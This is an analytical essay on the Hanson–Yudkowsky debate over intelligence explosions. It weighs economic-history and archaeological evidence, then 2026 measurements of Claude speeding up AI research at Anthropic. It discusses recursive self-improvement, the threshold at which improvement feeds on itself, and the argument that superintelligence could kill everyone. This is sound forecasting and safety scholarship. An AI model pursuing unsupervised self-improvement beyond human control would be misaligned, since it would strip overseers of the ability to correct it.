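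Two days after his replies, Yudkowsky used history differently in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have seen evolution but never an intelligence. The Believer thinks that brains with language might design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any. The dialogue shows how badly a sensible extrapolation could have failed just before humans appeared. A reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, the fault Yudkowsky had found in Hanson's reasoning in June. Yudkowsky agreed that it was one and added that if it proved anything, the debate would have just ended.

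### The exchange as a book

Most people who read the exchange now probably read it in the book that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2013. Hanson's post is chapter 12, on pages 65 to 71. It comes after a prologue of November posts, Hanson's "AI Go Foom", and Yudkowsky's June essay. Yudkowsky's "Observing Optimization" begins on page 72 and his "Life's Story Continues" on page 81. A reader who overlooks the dates would think Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question at once, but he answered it five months later.

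The book's 62 chapters leave out the other June posts, including *Outside View of Singularity*, so Hanson's post refers to a forecast that the reader has not seen. Yudkowsky's essay also has a new title, with "Intelligence Explosion" in place of "Singularity". This makes the essay look narrower than the debate it belonged to, because *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explicitly separates an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup.

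The book includes only the post authors' comments and links to the rest, so it omits the objections about mitochondria and cone snails. It also drops the question mark Hanson put after "Sexual" in his list of fossil events, though a summary of the debate near the end of the book keeps it.

Kaj Sotala wrote that summary, chapter 61, after Luke Muehlhauser asked him to in spring 2012. His account of the dispute over history follows Hanson's post closely, often word for word, and then gives Yudkowsky's answer about wolves and optimization velocity. It leaves out the five steps of farming and Yudkowsky's rejection of the label "meta-level determinism". Someone who read only this part could think Yudkowsky accepted the three-level ranking and doubted only that anyone could test it.

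Sotala found a weakness in the basic definition. Yudkowsky had argued that star formation differs from evolution because one star's success does not affect the next. Sotala objected that stars form from matter left by earlier processes, so star formation might also count as a cumulative search. He thought the idea needed more rigour, and he reported at the end that Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to agree.

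### Yudkowsky's second attempt

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, chapter 62, Yudkowsky tries to put his case more systematically. He lists Hanson's growth modes as one fact among many, alongside the progress of chess programs, computer chips and hominid brains. These follow different curves, and he argues that no single law of growth covers them all. He thinks a good theory should explain each curve by its underlying causes.

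In the same list, Yudkowsky wrote that a graph of the "order created per unit time" on Earth would show two discontinuities, one for the start of natural selection and one for human engineering. Those are the two past events in the top row of the ranking that Hanson had attributed to him. Yudkowsky had rejected the ranking as an account of growth, but he thought the top row was right on his own measure. He did not draw the graph or give a unit for measuring order.

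In section 2.1, Yudkowsky uses an argument by the economist Robert Lucas against Hanson's outside view. Economists had observed that unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, but their observations came from a time when the US Federal Reserve was holding inflation down. When the Fed stopped doing so, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a regularity may fail once policy changes the conditions behind it. Yudkowsky thought that growth curves produced by unmodified human brains would likewise fail once the brains changed.

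Yudkowsky illustrated this with computer chips. If researchers of constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, then researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after, reaching infinite speed after 36 months. He did not believe the 36-month figure, only that progress would be faster than the old curve implied. Lucas's argument gives a reason to distrust an old curve but does not provide a new curve, and Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

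Yudkowsky's other complaint was that users of the outside view choose different sets of past cases. Hanson compared a future singularity to farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online commenter compared it to past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky saw no way to settle which comparison was right, and he thought nobody knew enough to justify Hanson's narrow range of doubling times.

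Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's model of an economy of emulated brains allowed for more minds but not for larger, faster or better-designed ones. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Hanson, who read a draft, replied that every model has to leave something out, and that omitting a factor does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but thought these omissions made Hanson's estimate too low.

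*New report*, the announcement of the paper, describes a plan for settling such questions. Each side would state how much further ability it expects from a given investment in ability, and how those assumptions relate to historical experience, so that the historical record could rule some of them out. Hanson had attempted something similar in June 2008, when he turned Yudkowsky's essay into a ranking and compared it with the dates.

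## Where they part, and the evidence since 2008

Hanson's forecast depends on growth having held one rate, jumped and then settled at another, in which case the size of past jumps is some guide to the next one. If growth sped up all along, there were no jumps to average, and his factor of 60 to 250 has little support. Yudkowsky's argument depends more on the size of the jumps, since three equal ones would mean the arrival of human brains was nothing special. Smooth acceleration would be a different problem for him, because it would mean that people with unchanged brains can already produce self-reinforcing growth.

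### Steps or a single curve

David Roodman fitted a single curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In its simplest form the curve follows dy/dt = sy¹⁺ᴮ, where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is 0, output doubles at a fixed interval, as it does within one of Hanson's growth modes. If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman put B at about 0.55. Each doubling then takes 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about three times as long as the first. The curve reaches infinity around 2047.

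Roodman did not expect infinite output. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had used a similar curve, apparently as a joke, to predict an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population growth rate has roughly halved since its peak in 1968.

To show where the acceleration comes from, Roodman describes a toy economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Each generation adds its output to the stocks of labour, capital and skills. If technology stays fixed, output doubles every generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. If technology grows in the same way, it multiplies the effect of the other three, and output rises from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764.

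This is awkward for Yudkowsky because a curve can bend upwards towards infinity without an optimizer that rewrites itself. Roodman's economy grows along the same kind of curve as a self-improving AI whose growth follows dP/dt = kP², yet nobody in it has a better brain than their ancestors. More output supports more people and more research. Yudkowsky could reply that the toy economy supports his main intuition, since connecting one extra output back to the inputs made steady growth explosive.

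Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a real break from earlier growth. He added random shocks to the model, fitted it only to the data before a given date, and simulated thousands of paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths starting from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. His smooth curve implies that output should double within about nine years of 2019, whereas the previous doubling took nineteen. A jump followed by steady growth is what one would expect from Hanson's account.

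The model is almost no help in explaining farming. The series starts at about the time farming does, and its first two estimates are 5,000 years apart. Roodman left out earlier dates partly because the numbers are so conjectural. Garfinkel doubted that much could be concluded even from the later ancient estimates, and he rejected the stronger claim that growth rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

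Hanson's three modes came mainly from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, but the same data can also be described in other ways. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used DeLong's series too and found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and that assessment seems right.

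### Did farmers multiply faster?

Researchers can use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations without relying on historians' guesses. Larger populations leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated remains from a period roughly indicates its population. Older remains are more likely to have decayed, which can make a stable population look like a growing one, so researchers have to correct for the loss.

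Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used this method in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016). They found that human populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. They suggested that climate or human biology had determined the growth rate everywhere. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015) gives a rate of 0.041% for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, whose hearths supplied the charcoal.

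A growth rate of 0.04% means a doubling about every 1,700 years. At that pace, Hanson's 10,000 protohumans would have become 4 million people in 15,000 years instead of two million years. Perhaps foragers began to multiply some 145 times faster when the last ice age ended. The next speedup, to a doubling every 15 years, would then be about 115-fold, and the two jumps would be closer in size than Hanson's 250-fold and 60-fold. But farming would not have caused the first jump. Alternatively, Hanson's doubling time of a quarter of a million years may average many spurts and collapses, in which case there was no steady hunting mode. Kelly told Wyoming Public Media, in *UW Archeologists Co-Author Study Challenging Common Knowledge On Population Growth*, that the only big demographic change may have come in the nineteenth century. If so, a forecast based on the usual size of a jump would rest on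 a single case.

Either way, Hanson would lose farming, his best counterexample to the ranking.

Other archaeologists do find an effect. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, an indicator of how many children people had. The two measures were correlated, and both showed faster growth after farming arrived. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable shift in growth to about a century after the first evidence of rice farming, though the period studied is too short to compare directly with other regions.

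These results may be compatible with Zahid's. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then fell for a thousand years. A boom like this would stand out in a study of the first farmers but nearly disappear in an average over ten thousand years. If this boom was typical, farming mostly raised the number of people the land could support and did not permanently raise the population's growth rate. Farming would then hardly count as a meta innovation by Hanson's definition.

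Yudkowsky's picture of many badly fed farmers replacing fewer well-fed hunters holds up better. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) report in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* that researchers associate early farming with both faster population growth and more illness and death. They explain this by proposing that mothers had so many more children that more survived in total, even though a smaller share did.

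### What came before farming and industry

Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to set off another great speedup in growth. He has historical support if writing or scientific thinking set off the earlier ones, but he needs other arguments if practical skills and large numbers of people were enough.

Hanson was more right about writing than he realised. In 2008 he conceded that it appeared at roughly the same time as farming. But people in the Fertile Crescent were cultivating cereals by about 9500 BC, and the oldest known writing, on clay tablets from Uruk in what is now Iraq, dates from around 3300 BC, when more than half of the farming era was over. Most of the tablets are accounts of grain, animals and rations, which suggests that officials already had a surplus to manage. The Incas ran a farming empire without a script and kept their records on knotted cords.

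Writing came after farming, as Yudkowsky conceded in his first reply, so it cannot have caused it. His better candidate is language, which Roodman places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. But if language alone were enough, farming should not have taken another thirty thousand years. Farming also began independently in at least half a dozen regions in the millennia after the ice age, so a warmer climate or population growth probably played a part. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues for population growth, using radiocarbon dates from the area around seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants. This explanation is close to Hanson's suggestion that a new growth mode becomes possible once the old economy is dense enough.

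The jump in growth that came with industry is a harder case. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the conditions for lasting growth, distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the eighteenth century, craftsmen knew many techniques but had little idea why they worked, so improvements tended to stall. In his account, growth lasted once science and craft began to correct and extend each other. For example, the first steam engines depended on seventeenth-century experiments with air pressure, and the theory of heat engines, which came a century after the first engines, drew on the engines already built.

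This supports Yudkowsky's view, because the decisive change was in how people searched for improvements, and their discoveries made the search better. But Mokyr also stresses skilled craftsmen, correspondence between scholars and a society willing to put up with disruption. These resemble Hanson's networks of specialists much more than a way of thinking that one person could adopt alone. Hanson probably gave scientific thinking too little weight, but he was probably right that it needed a large and well-connected economy to be of much use.

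Robert Allen, another economic historian, gives a more material explanation. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have disputed the claim about wages, finding that women who spun yarn by hand earned very little. If Allen is right, the first machines needed only the right prices, not a meta-level change. His argument explains why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain better than it explains why growth continued for two centuries in countries with different wages and fuel costs. Hanson's theory has to explain that continued growth, and Mokyr's feedback between science and craft accounts for it better than Allen's prices do.

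A third explanation is that larger populations have more ideas, and everyone can use the good ones. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work influenced Roodman, pointed to a natural experiment. At the end of the ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases with very different geography can't prove much, but they fit Hanson's view that ordinary growth can prepare the next transition. They also fit Yudkowsky's concession that farming fed back into thinking by supporting more thinkers.

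### AI that works on AI

In 2008, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could point to a machine that helped design its successor. A strong speedup from such machines would support Yudkowsky's causal argument even without evidence from the fossil record, while a weak one would favour Hanson, who doubted that machines would quickly make good use of access to their own code.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated Claude's role in its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated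 it was. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, and none of the work ran without people.

One weakness is that Claude was used to grade Claude. The share of tasks Claude does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks still left to people are the bottleneck.

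The evaluation group METR tried to measure the speed itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

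The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

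The index is closer than population to what Yudkowsky meant by optimization velocity. But it has no natural unit, so a steady rise on one scale can look like acceleration on another. It also doesn't measure output, so it is no test of Hanson's forecast for the economy.

It is also only a partial test of recursive self-improvement. People set the goals and supervise the work, other companies supply the chips, and Claude helps build later models but doesn't completely redesign itself. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Yudkowsky's "flat or foom" claim was about a mind improving itself without outside help, so a moderate speedup with people involved doesn't refute it.

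Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and grew no faster than before, better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, the researchers' speedup must be the square of the speedup in discovery. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that researchers were sped up 4 to 9 times, then raised this to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. Staff informally reported about 12.

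Hanson and Yudkowsky could each cite this calculation in support of his view. A tenfold gain in research labour within about a year is the kind of change Yudkowsky expected once an optimizer's products began to do the optimizing. But most of that gain did not carry through to the final result, because experiments and training runs did not speed up to match. By the same square-root rule, an AI that did a million times as much research would find new methods only a thousand times as fast. That is still an enormous speedup, but the shortfall shows how much the pace of discovery depends on things other than thought.

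Karthik Tadepalli questioned how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he pointed out that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He used a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, so he concluded that AI's share is under half. One could object that the extra computers were worth buying only because of the AI, so the dispute is partly about what to call a cause. It still matters to Hanson's case, because a loop that needs ever more chips from outside grows together with the rest of the economy.

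The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that AI assistance was the main cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* traced that speedup to OpenAI and argued that Anthropic had a similar one late in 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the new kind of training later than OpenAI. That would be ordinary innovation of the sort Hanson describes, in which people find a better technique and rivals catch up. The public scores don't rule this out, though METR's redacted evidence might.

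The shape of the growth line over the next few years should be more informative than the doubling. A line that becomes steeper and then stays straight would look like one of Hanson's transitions on a very small scale. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, the line must keep bending upwards. In his comparison with a uranium pile, a doubling corresponds to a k of 0.5, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Even if AI caused the whole speedup, the process was well below the threshold of 1 over the past year. But k need not stay at 0.5, since the share of work that Claude leads can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

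Tom Davidson drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion would require the loop to keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. A doubling without much sign of a bottleneck counts against the view that experiments severely limit progress from the start, but they may still begin to limit it later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.

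Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Hanson developed his rival scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which large numbers of emulated brains compete in an economy that doubles every month or so. His guess that brain emulation was the likely route to machine labour has done badly so far, since the AI now speeding up research at Anthropic did not come from scanning anyone's brain. His expectation of many competitors has done better, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each led for a time and neither has moved far ahead of the other.
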